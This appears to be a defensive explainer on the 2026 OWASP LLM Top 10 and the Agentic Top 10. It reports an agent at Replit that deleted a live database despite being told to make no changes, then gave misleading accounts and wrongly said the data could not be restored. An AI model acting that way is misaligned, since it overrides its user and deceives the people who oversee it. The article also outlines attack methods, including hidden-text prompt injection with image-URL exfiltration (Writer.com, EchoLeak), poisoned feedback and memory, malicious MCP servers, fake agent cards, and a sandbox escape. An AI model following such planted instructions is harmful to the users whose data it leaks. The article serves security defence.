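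OWASP's main safeguard is least privilege for data sources. The application should fetch only what the user is allowed to see, so that the model never receives records it shouldn't disclose. This works for databases and documents but not for training data, because a model has no separate permission for each fact it has learnt. Developers therefore have to remove sensitive material before training.

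### LLM03: Excessive agency

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer questions about its internal documents. The developers install a ready-made connector that can also edit and delete files, which is more functionality than the job requires. They let the assistant log in with an account that can open every department's folders, so it has excessive permissions. It also acts without asking anyone, which is excessive autonomy. An employee types "get rid of the old drafts", meaning that the assistant should remove them from the search results, and it deletes them from the server.

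OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous output as well as from manipulated output. The entry therefore applies even when there is no attacker, and a company can't dismiss it just because it trusts its users.

The remedies follow from the causes: fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10 and co-led the 2026 edition, gives more specific advice, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*. He recommends using read-only tools in place of general connectors, making requests under the user's own restricted identity, putting a policy check between the model and the systems it reaches, and requiring human approval for anything hard to reverse. Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises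 reading his argument with both roles in mind. However, none of these measures requires an Exabeam product.

Excessive agency rose three places on the list, but the Japanese company NTTデータ先端技術 found that OWASP had added little to the text. The company concludes that the problem OWASP described earlier has now shown up in practice, which seems right.

### LLM04: Supply chain

Most teams that build an LLM application download a trained model, software packages, datasets and perhaps an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining it). Any of these can contain a flaw, or an attacker can replace it before the team receives it.

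For example, an attacker might take over the account of someone who publishes a popular adapter and upload an altered file. The new version performs as well as the old one on ordinary tests and misbehaves only on certain inputs. Nobody can read through millions of numerical weights the way a programmer can read a suspicious software package line by line, so the team depends heavily on knowing where the file came from.

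The main safeguard is therefore provenance, a record of where each component came from and who has changed it since. Teams can pin exact versions and compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher posted. The comparison catches a file that someone swapped in transit, but it doesn't help if the publisher's own copy was bad.

### LLM05: Data and model poisoning

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves. It can happen during the original training, during fine-tuning (further training for a particular job), or later, when an application adds documents to its collection or keeps learning from its users.

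Suppose a software company retrains its support assistant every month on the answers that customers rated most helpful. An attacker opens a few hundred accounts and gives the top rating to every answer that recommends a "repair tool", which is malware. After a few rounds of retraining, the assistant recommends the tool to everyone. Some poisoning is harder to notice because it plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

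Checking permissions on each request does little against this, because the corruption happened before the request arrived. The main safeguard is to control what enters the data. The company needs to know where each item came from, look for unusual patterns such as a few hundred new accounts that all like the same answer, and keep earlier versions of the model to return to. OWASP also recommends sandboxing, which means isolating a process from systems it doesn't need to reach.

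A downloaded model that somebody has poisoned fits both this entry and the supply chain entry.

### LLM06: Unbounded consumption

The 2025 edition widened the 2023 list's entry for denial of service to unbounded consumption, because an attacker can do serious damage while the service stays up. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains a variant, "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the operator's computing bill. One simple method is to ask the model for an answer with an enormous minimum length.

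In 2026, OWASP centred the entry on this difference in cost. Suppose, for example, that an operator pays $10 for every million tokens its model generates and allows each account 60 questions an hour. If an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens, a user who asks all 60 questions costs 30 cents an hour. An attacker who words each question so that the model reasons for 50,000 tokens costs $30 an hour within the same limit. Tools widen the gap, because a single question can set off a chain of searches and further model calls.

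A limit on the number of requests is therefore no longer enough. According to Invicti, OWASP now recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when it consumes too much. The entry also covers people who query a model enough to train a copy on its answers, which the 2023 list treated separately as model theft.

Unbounded consumption rose four places, more than any other entry, although Invicti gives that distinction to excessive agency.

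### LLM07: Misinformation

In this list, misinformation means false, incomplete or unsupported output that looks credible enough for a person or another program to act on. Models produce it because they sometimes invent things, were trained on biased data, or were asked an ambiguous question.

Invicti gives the example of a developer's AI assistant that reviews code and reports problems. The assistant invents a security flaw and files a ticket marked critical, and the on-call engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. OWASP recommends grounding answers in current, authoritative sources and checking claims before the application acts on them.

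Misinformation is arguably a quality problem that doesn't belong on a security list. Nobody attacked the assistant, and it acted within its permissions. If an accounting program adds up a column wrongly, its makers call that a bug and don't alert the security team. The practitioners who voted on the 2026 list seem to have taken a similar view, since they ranked misinformation near the bottom.

OWASP replies that the consequences have changed. The 2025 edition mainly covered users who trust fluent text too readily. Models now also write production code, authorise actions and direct other agents, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" (quoted by Invicti).

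The reply is convincing for applications that act on the model's output. Suppose an assistant with permission to close customer accounts confuses two people with the same name and closes the wrong account. A permission check would allow this, so only a check on the facts would catch the mistake. Attackers can also exploit errors they did not cause. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing the same name can publish malware under it.

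The reply is weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions. Eric points out that a made-up passage in a summary does harm as soon as somebody believes it, even if the chatbot has no tools or permissions. He is right, but errors in a badly edited handbook do harm in the same way. If a company's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, its security team probably can't do much about it.

### LLM08: Hidden context exposure

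In 2025, this entry was called system prompt leakage and dealt with users getting a model to reveal the developer's standing instructions. The renamed entry covers everything the application gives the model without showing the user, including tool descriptions and any internal policy documents it retrieves.

A shop might give its assistant a hidden instruction to offer 20% off to customers who threaten to leave. If one customer gets the model to reveal the instruction and posts it online, others can make the same threat to get the discount. This embarrasses the shop and costs it some money. The damage is much worse if the hidden text contains a password, or if it describes an internal tool in enough detail for an attacker to target it with a prompt injection. OWASP therefore rates such exposures anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do next.

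Telling the model to keep its instructions secret is a poor safeguard. OWASP advises developers to assume that users will discover the hidden context, to keep credentials out of it, and never to rely on it to control what each user is allowed to do. In the shop's case, the ordering software should decide who qualifies for a discount. A customer who read the whole prompt would then learn only that discounts exist.

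### LLM09: Vector and embedding weaknesses

Many applications find relevant documents by meaning instead of by keyword. They convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector), so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They also convert the user's question and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

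A passage can be close in meaning to a user's question even if the user isn't allowed to read it. Suppose a law firm puts all its clients' files into one index. A lawyer working for one client asks about the terms of a merger, and the closest passage comes from a rival client's file. The search returns that passage, as it was designed to, and the model repeats it to the lawyer.

The main safeguard is a vector database that records who may read each passage and filters out passages the user may not read before anything reaches the model. Asking the model to ignore other clients' documents would be much less reliable. Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding, so the index needs as much protection as the documents. The entry also covers planted documents, which overlap with poisoning.

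### LLM10: Improper output handling

The last entry is the closest to the Web Top 10. Programmers have learnt not to trust what users type, but they may still pass their own model's output directly to a browser, a database or a command line. If an attacker has influenced that output, the result can be cross-site scripting, SQL injection or an attacker's code running on the server.

Willison (2023), in *Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection*, reports a case found by Kai Greshake and the security company PromptArmor. Writer.com's assistant could summarise web pages and use a customer's private documents. The researchers instructed the model, in white text on a web page's white background, to end its summary with an image whose address pointed to their server and contained the text of the user's document. When the user's browser requested the image to display it, the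 request sent that text to the researchers.

The attacker had manipulated the model, which is LLM01, but the document leaked because the application displayed an image from an arbitrary address. The 2026 edition now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside material in this way. It also covers terminals that act on control codes in the text they display, which an attacker can use to hide or rewrite what a programmer sees.

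The main safeguard is to treat the model's output as untrusted input and make it safe for its destination. The techniques are old and dependable, and include parameterised queries for databases, encoding for web pages, and a short list of approved addresses for images. Invicti thinks the entry fell from fifth to tenth because the other risks have become more urgent, not because this one has shrunk.

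### Designing for a model that attackers can fool

No defence against prompt injection is complete, so OWASP advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," in a passage that Invicti quotes. They should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

The issue tracker attack shows what this means in practice. The planted text still deceives the model, but the developers can stop the attack at several later points:

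1. They give the assistant access only to the project the employee is working on, so it can't open the company's other code.
2. They give it a read-only tool, so it can't post what it has read somewhere public.
3. If the job does require posting, a policy check outside the model refuses to send private material to a public page.
4. A person approves anything that remains and would be hard to undo.

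The first point qualifies Wilson's recommendation to run the assistant under the user's own identity. Doing so stops the assistant from exceeding the user's rights, but in this attack those were the rights the attacker wanted. The assistant's identity has to have narrower rights than the user's. Each restriction also makes the assistant less useful, since an assistant that can't post can't answer bug reports.

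Eric read the safeguards for all ten entries and found that six rely mainly on least privilege, authorisation outside the model, and checks on output where another system uses it. The six are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. For each of them, developers can put the main defence somewhere along the path of a single request.

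OWASP's diagram of the list, which Eric describes, helps explain why containment matters so much. It shows the attacker's ways in on the outside, the resulting harms in the centre, and between them four entries that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. The same injection might produce a silly answer in one application and a stolen database in another, depending on how many of the four the developers have left unaddressed. OWASP recommends planning the defence from the harms outwards. A hospital and a games company will disagree about which harm would be worst for them, and so about which entry to deal with first, whatever its rank.

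Eric's count is, if anything, a little strict. A spending cap is also part of the system around the model, and it works even if the model doesn't detect wasteful requests. Containment also helps against misinformation when the output triggers an action, because the application can check the facts first, but it can't stop a reader from believing a false summary.

The advice helps least against supply chain attacks and poisoning. Tight permissions will limit what a poisoned model can do, but they won't make its answers right. A malicious software package may do harm without involving the model. It runs with the application's rights and bypasses the checks that the developers built to contain the model, so the team has to catch it before installing it.

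## Why does OWASP keep a separate list for AI agents, and what is in it?

The LLM Top 10 already had an entry for models with too much freedom to act. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the Agentic Top 10 in December 2025, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote that OWASP "had already talked about excessive agency" but needed to go deeper into the security of agents.

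OWASP separates the two lists by whether a model is a component or an actor. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP makes this distinction explicit in the latest LLM Top 10 and tells teams to use both lists for an actor. A help-desk model becomes an actor when the company lets it issue refunds with the company's credentials. The payment system then receives a valid request from an authorised account, even if the customer talked the model into a refund they didn't deserve. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* similarly notes that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

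Mend.io, which sells software security tools, suggests asking whether an AI system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. It reads OWASP as telling teams to switch from the LLM list to the agent list once the model can take actions. Using both lists is better, because an agent is still an LLM application whose answers appear in a user's browser and whose tokens cost money.

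OWASP could have covered this distinction with a longer entry on excessive agency instead of a second list. In a press release, OWASP (2025) quoted Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, as saying that real deployments of agents had revealed "a different class of threats". The format probably mattered as well. Adding half a dozen agent risks to a list of ten would have meant dropping as many others, and a company with only a chatbot would have had to read about forged messages between agents.

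### From a taxonomy to a top ten

The Agentic Top 10 grew out of *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, a longer taxonomy that OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (hence "ASI" in the entry numbers) published in February 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions counts 15 threats in that version, some new and some amplified forms of threats already in the LLM Top 10. OWASP drew on earlier attempts, including a ten-entry list by the company Precize. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, reproduces that list.

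OWASP released the current version of the taxonomy, *Agentic AI* (2025), alongside the Top 10 in December. It lists 17 threats, with supply chain compromise and abuse of the protocols agents use to communicate as new additions. OWASP seems to have changed its mind about supply chains, because the document still says that agents need no separate supply chain threat when the LLM Top 10 has one.

OWASP presented the first public draft of the Top 10 at an online kick-off event and opened a consultation. More than 100 people contributed, and an expert review board evaluated the result. OWASP's announcements don't explain how it chose or ordered the ten entries, but comparing the descriptions shows roughly what happened to the 17 threats.

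Most of them have an obvious successor. OWASP appears to have combined privilege compromise with identity spoofing, and user manipulation with overloading human reviewers. It widened "cascading hallucinations" (false statements that spread from one agent to another) to cover failures of any kind.

Two threats have no entry of their own. The omission of resource overload matters little, because the LLM Top 10 covers it as unbounded consumption. It is harder to understand why the list has no entry for "repudiation and untraceability", which means that nobody can reconstruct what an agent did or why. The list instead includes logging as a safeguard for the other entries. Yet practitioners have repeatedly voted to keep logging failures on the Web Top 10, and OWASP's guide to scoring AI vulnerabilities still includes untraceability among the core risks of agents.

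### Hijacked goals and misused tools

**Agent goal hijack (ASI01)** occurs when an attacker's text changes the goal an agent is pursuing. An agent turns a request into a goal and then plans the steps, and it may read the attacker's text along the way. OWASP's taxonomy also describes gradual plan injection, in which a series of small sub-goals moves the agent away from its task while each step looks reasonable. OWASP's press release still used an earlier name for ASI01, "Agent Behavior Hijacking".

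The best-known example is EchoLeak, the e-mail attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead, tells it like this:

1. An attacker e-mails someone at a company and hides instructions in the thread.
2. The recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread.
3. Copilot reads the hidden text, which asks for the full conversation and earlier attachments.
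4. Copilot stops summarising and sends that material to the attacker, using the recipient's own permissions.

Sotiropoulos labels this a variant. In the original EchoLeak exploit, which the company Aim Security disclosed, Copilot didn't send any mail. The data leaked through the address of an image in its answer, much as in the Writer.com case. EchoLeak demonstrated a serious vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, but is not known to have been used to steal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

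The original exploit is also an odd example for a list about agents. Copilot read documents and wrote text, which the software around it mishandled. The LLM Top 10 covers that sequence under prompt injection and improper output handling.

The main safeguard is to compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a summary, the agent has no reason to send mail outside the company, so the surrounding software can block the message or ask the user first. OWASP also suggests using a second model to detect changes in the agent's goal. A second model may catch clumsy attacks, but an attacker who can fool the agent can try to fool that model too.

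In **ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation**, the agent uses a permitted tool in a way that does damage. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts the instruction "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies input that makes current records look old. The agent deletes them and e-mails the attacker a summary with the affected data. Each call passes its permission check, so the harm comes from the calls' arguments and sequence.

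OWASP recommends validating each call before it runs and limiting how often an agent may use a tool. The tool in this example is defined too vaguely. If it accepted only record numbers, and ordinary code checked each record's date, the attacker would have far fewer ways to misuse it.

OWASP's example is Amazon Q, a coding assistant. *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, an article by the security company Koi Security that Digitpatrox reposted, reports that somebody got a malicious change into the assistant's code in July 2025. The change contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, with options that switched off every confirmation prompt. The altered version was available for five days, and over a million developers had the extension installed. Amazon says this version did not function, so the attack apparently failed.

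### Borrowed authority

**ASI03 is identity and privilege abuse.** An agent usually acts with credentials that belong to a person or a company. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its rights to carry out instructions from someone who has fewer rights. Agents make this easier because they pass work, and sometimes credentials, to one another.

In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub access token, which leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then have it publish or delete a private code repository.

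The main safeguard is a short-lived token that works only for the current task. OWASP adds that agents should delegate privileges to one another only in predefined workflows. Auth0, which sells login and identity services, recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee it works for.

The launch post lists no incident for ASI03, but one candidate appears among the proposed additions to OWASP's *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, the project's running record of cases. In March 2025, an attacker broke into the control dashboard of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, and queued two prompts. The agent transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, to the attacker. The theft depended heavily on an ordinary break-in to a human operator's dashboard.

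### What agents load, run and remember

**ASI04 covers agentic supply chain vulnerabilities.** A conventional application gets most of its components before release, when a team can inspect them. An agent may also add tools, prompts and other agents while it is running. Many of the tools come through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data.

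In September 2025, Koi Security found what it calls the first malicious MCP server in the wild. The package impersonated the e-mail service Postmark and sent mail correctly, but it also sent the attacker a blind copy of every message. The agent gave no sign of trouble because it was doing what the user had asked.

OWASP's launch post instead cites an exploit that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated against GitHub's MCP server. Text in a public bug report caused a developer's agent to leak the contents of private repositories. The server was genuine, so this looks more like prompt injection than a supply chain attack.

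*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists signatures and fingerprint checks for this entry. These work for a package on the user's own machine, but they do much less for a server that somebody else runs, because the operator can change what the server does without the user downloading anything new.

**ASI05** covers unexpected code execution. Many agents write and run scripts, which is a large part of their appeal. In a demonstration, the firm Positive Security gave Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, a routine task that led it to a web page the researchers controlled. Auto-GPT followed an instruction on the page to download and run a script. The script then escaped from its container, an isolated environment meant to hold such code, and ran on the host computer.

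In November 2025, Koi Security disclosed three flaws in official extensions for Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The extensions inserted text into system commands without making it safe, so a hostile page in Claude's search results could run code on the user's computer. Anthropic rated the flaws as high severity and patched them. Programmers have known how to avoid this kind of mistake for decades, but the agent made it possible for an outside web page to exploit it.

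The main safeguard is a sandbox without access to valuable credentials. OWASP also wants a person to review generated code that asks for elevated privileges. The sandbox needs testing too, since a badly configured container offered little protection in the Auto-GPT case.

**ASI06, memory and context poisoning**, is the risk that an attacker plants false information among the summaries, preferences and earlier results that an agent stores and relies on. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records in memory that chartered flights are free. In another, several customer service agents share one memory, so when one customer gets an invented refund policy into it, the agents apply that policy to everyone's claims.

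OWASP cites a demonstration against Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and kept influencing its answers in later sessions. The safeguards are to check information before storing it, keep users' memories apart, and save snapshots so operators can return to a clean state. Checking is the difficult part because a false refund policy looks much like a new one. The application should therefore record who supplied each item and accept policies only from staff.

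### When agents work together

**ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication,** covers agents that exchange plans and results without verifying the sender. An attacker can then forge messages, alter them in transit, or replay old ones. For example, if an attacker replays a genuine "release the order" message, a warehouse agent may ship the goods twice.

The security company Trustwave demonstrated a related attack on Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents find and instruct one another. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its abilities. Trustwave put a fake card with inflated claims in an open directory, and the agent that assigned work chose the impostor, which could then intercept sensitive data.

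OWASP's main safeguards are signed messages, encryption, and authentication in both directions. These would stop forgery and tampering, but not necessarily Trustwave's attack, because a dishonest agent can sign its messages under its own name. Somebody also has to decide which agents may join the directory and verify what they claim about themselves.

**ASI08, cascading failures**, covers cases where one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. Sotiropoulos imagines a company whose detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert, isolate parts of the network and shut down services, so the company causes its own outage, possibly without any attacker being involved.

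The main safeguard is to slow the spread by limiting how many systems one alert can affect and separating groups of agents. A second check also helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the detection agent raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet hours. If a second agent examines the traffic itself, with the same error rate and unrelated errors, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of those hours. If it just accepts the first agent's alert, the rate stays at 2%. For two agents that run on the same model, the rate will probably be in between, because they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

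The launch post names no incident for either ASI07 or ASI08.

### Trusting people and rogue agents

**ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation.** People tend to believe an agent that sounds confident. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. But a poisoned memory has corrupted the verification, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. An attacker can also tire reviewers out by sending more requests than they can properly read.

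This entry is more important than its low position on the list suggests, because many of the others rely on human approval as a fallback. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can focus on high-risk ones. It would also help to show reviewers the invoice and bank details directly, because if they see only the agent's summary, they are mostly relying on the agent's own account of its work.

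The launch post doesn't name a case for ASI09 either. A contributor has proposed Freysa, an agent that guarded a pot of cryptocurrency in a game where players paid for each attempt to talk it into a transfer. In November 2024, a player succeeded on the 482nd attempt and won about $47,000. But ASI09 describes an agent deceiving a person, which is the reverse of what happened in the game.

**ASI10 (rogue agents)** covers agents that depart from their intended purpose and keep acting, perhaps because of repeated injections, a compromised component or a gradual drift in behaviour. OWASP's example is the database deletion at Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests.

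In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent then ran a command that deleted the application's live production database. Sotiropoulos writes that the agent had invented a maintenance task and gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. It also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Sotiropoulos calls the database Replit's own, but it held Lemkin's data.

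This case involved no attacker but did cause harm, although Lemkin recovered the data. Whether the agent "lied" matters little to someone who needs the database back, and the question is harder than the headlines suggested. Models also produce false statements when nothing is at stake, and Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in inverted commas.

OWASP recommends monitoring agents for unusual behaviour, restricting their autonomy and hosting them in controlled environments. It acknowledges that no cryptographic method can yet prove that a model is in its proper state. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases, so that an agent working on the code could no longer reach the live data.

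This entry has loose boundaries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorts 451 records under OWASP's headings, counts an agent as rogue even when a criminal operates it, though such an agent may be doing exactly what its operator told it to do.

### Least agency

Least privilege, an old rule in security, gives a program only the access it needs. The Agentic Top 10 adds the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Least agency limits both what an agent can reach and how much it may decide for itself once it has access.

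The refund agent has to issue refunds, so the company can't remove that permission. Least privilege might limit it to $100 per refund and to customers with a recent order. An attacker who fooled the agent could still obtain 500 refunds overnight, worth $50,000, without exceeding its permissions. Under least agency, the company might let the agent issue ten refunds a day on its own and require approval for the rest, so an attacker could obtain at most $1,000 a day without approval.

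The company could go further and let ordinary code decide who qualifies for a refund, while the model only writes the letter. The model would then be a component again rather than an agent, and most of the agentic list would no longer apply to it. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, describes OWASP's principle as avoiding autonomy, particularly where it "adds no value", and applying a fixed refund rule may well be such a case.

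Least agency adds less to the LLM Top 10 than it does to least privilege. The LLM Top 10 already listed excessive autonomy as one of the three causes of excessive agency, and least agency is largely the same idea stated as a rule. Cyber Security News reports that the 2026 LLM Top 10 now recommends least agency too.

WorkOS, which sells login software, pairs least agency with observability, meaning that operators can see what an agent is doing and why. The pairing is sensible, but WorkOS goes too far in tracing every risk on the list to a failure of one or both. The fake Postmark package would have copied the mail of even an agent with almost no autonomy, and the agent's own log would have shown a normal message to the right person.

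### Is it prompt injection all over again?

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says that two older entries, prompt injection and excessive agency, appear throughout the agentic list. It sees this as a natural extension, though a sceptic could say that much of the list restates those two entries.

OWASP's record of incidents partly supports the sceptic. OWASP files EchoLeak under goal hijack, tool misuse and memory poisoning. It files a prompt injection flaw in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, under seven of the ten entries. Labels that apply so broadly don't help a developer much in deciding what to repair. The launch post uses the GitHub exploit to illustrate supply chain vulnerabilities, but the record lists it under five other entries.

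One way to test the objection is to imagine that prompt injection were impossible and every agent had only the permissions its task required. For each agentic risk, the table lists the nearest entry in the 2026 LLM Top 10 and what would remain of the risk in that case.

| Agentic entry | Nearest LLM entry | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | LLM01 Prompt injection | Very little |
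| ASI02 Tool misuse | LLM03 Excessive agency | Mistakes over ambiguous requests |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege | LLM03 Excessive agency | Stolen or forged identities |
| ASI04 Supply chain | LLM04 Supply chain | Most of it |
| ASI05 Code execution | LLM10 Improper output handling | Faulty code that the agent writes itself |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | LLM01, LLM05 and LLM09 | False facts in memory |
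| ASI07 Inter-agent communication | None | Most of it |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | LLM07 Misinformation, in part | Most of it |
| ASI09 Human trust | LLM07 Misinformation, in part | Persuasive but wrong advice |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | LLM03 Excessive agency, in part | Misuse of access that the task does need |

The objection is right about ASI01 and most of ASI02, and fairly strong against ASI03 and ASI06. OWASP writes in the taxonomy that goal manipulation extends prompt injection and that tool misuse relates to excessive agency. The overlap has grown since then, because the 2026 LLM Top 10 widened prompt injection to include instructions that persist in memory. The Replit deletion doesn't help OWASP's case much either. No injection took place, but it was a clear example of excessive agency because the agent had access to a live database it didn't need.

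The objection fails for ASI04 (supply chain), but only because supply chain attacks never depended on prompt injection, and the LLM Top 10 already covers them. It also fails for ASI07 (communication between agents), which has no real counterpart in the LLM Top 10. Even a model immune to prompt injection would act on a forged order if it could not check the sender. Finally, it fails for ASI08 (cascading failures), because an unintentional error can spread through any number of agents even if their permissions are modest. The LLM Top 10 partially covers this risk, since OWASP describes cascading hallucinations as an extension of misinformation, but the misinformation entry includes little guidance on stopping an error once other agents have started to act on it.

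Overlap would be less of a problem if readers took the entries as stages of an attack. TechRepublic describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the result. A defender can step in at each stage, so naming each one can be useful. In the Web Top 10, by contrast, OWASP groups weaknesses by root cause where it can. By that standard, a cascading failure is mostly a symptom, and tool misuse often is too.

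There is little evidence for ASI07 and ASI08, which are arguably the newest entries. OWASP's record for ASI07 has demonstrations such as Trustwave's, and Sotiropoulos had to make up an example for ASI08. This may only mean that few companies were running groups of agents in 2025, or that those that did hadn't disclosed their failures. A company whose only agent never communicates with another can leave ASI07 for later, but it should still read ASI08, because the agent's mistakes can also spread through ordinary software.

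## Should votes or incident records decide the ranking?

OWASP ranked the first two editions of the LLM Top 10 on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it gave a practitioner vote three quarters of the weight and incident records one quarter. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security vendor, that the project had never before had enough data to influence the decision, and that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. The Web Top 10 gives data more weight, using it to choose eight of the ten entries and a survey to choose the other two.

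### How OWASP combined the two

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort each record into a category. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers to sort.

Wilson's account doesn't name the databases. A public index called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* gives an idea of how such a collection is assembled. It has more than 7,000 entries, mapped to both of OWASP's AI lists. According to the software page *genai incidents*, its sources include the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's security advisories, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The index is about as large as OWASP's collection, but they may be different collections.

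Some of the incident data comes from vulnerability databases, whose entries describe flaws that nobody may ever have exploited. Only part of the data can therefore show what has caused real-world harm, although Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows this.

Neither Wilson's account nor the summaries by Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine explain how OWASP checked the classifiers. The usual method is to have people label a random sample without seeing the classifiers' answers, then count the disagreements. Even a 5% error rate would put about 330 records in the wrong category, which may be more than a rare category has in total. Consistent errors would distort the ranking more than random ones. If the classifiers filed prompt injection attacks like EchoLeak under their outcome (sensitive information disclosure), prompt injection would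 look rare however often it happened.

According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders favoured the vote because they wanted the list to reflect a consensus and feared that one unusual year of records might outweigh what practitioners have learnt from experience. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the records to move an entry "by a tier" when perception and evidence differ widely.

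These accounts give the weights but not the exact formula or the scores for each entry. The simplest version would be:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × records score

The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, to show what such a formula does.

| Entry | Vote | Records | Combined, 75% vote | Combined, 50% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 96 | 10 | 74.5 | 53 |
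| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Hidden context exposure | 42 | 22 | 37 | 32 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 40 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

On the vote alone, misinformation would rank last of the five entries. Its records score is 60 points higher than its vote score, and because records carry a quarter of the weight, the gap adds 15 points. That lifts it above two other entries but leaves it far from the top. Prompt injection loses 21.5 points but stays first because of its large lead in the vote. If the vote carried only half the weight, prompt injection would drop to third.

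In this example, prompt injection loses first place if the vote's weight falls below about 70%. The real ranking may be less sensitive to the weight, but the weight is still a judgement, because the leaders' reasons for favouring the vote over the records would support 65% or 85% as well as they support 75%.

The published results suggest that OWASP probably didn't use a weighted average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the records fully agree. If that means it was second in both, its average would be 2 and it would have topped the list. OWASP therefore probably either used scores that reflect how far apart the entries were or made an exception for prompt injection. The leaders say that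 the 75–25 balance determined every final rank, which suggests that OWASP used scores. However, Invicti writes that prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which suggests an exception, since a formula would not take that explanation into account.

### Where the vote and the records disagreed

Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records, which Invicti says was the widest gap on the list. It finished seventh. The software vendor Superblocks writes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the incident data also raised unbounded consumption above its place in the vote, which partly explains that entry's four-place rise.

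Excessive agency did well in both the votes and the incident records. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's press release, called it the risk where expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti's article makes the same claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's remark about sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency's rise to third place still has better support than a vote alone could give it.

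Votes and incident records disagreed sharply on two risks. OWASP took the records as a sign that practitioners had underestimated misinformation, but on prompt injection it sided with the practitioners and argued that the records were misleading. Both readings could be right, but each needs its own evidence, because otherwise OWASP could dismiss any count it disagreed with.

Incident records may well overstate how common misinformation is. Wrong answers are easy to notice and make good news stories, for example when a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented. A successful prompt injection may go unnoticed because the user sees what looks like an ordinary summary. A database that relies on public reports will therefore collect more wrong answers than prompt injections, even if both happen equally often.

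The vote probably understates the harm from misinformation, because voters who regard it as a quality problem rather than a security problem would have ranked it low regardless.

### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP uses the term "defense effect" to explain why public databases contain fewer prompt injection incidents. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. The reasoning is sound in general. Measles is rare in countries that vaccinate against it, and it would be foolish to stop vaccinating because cases are rare.

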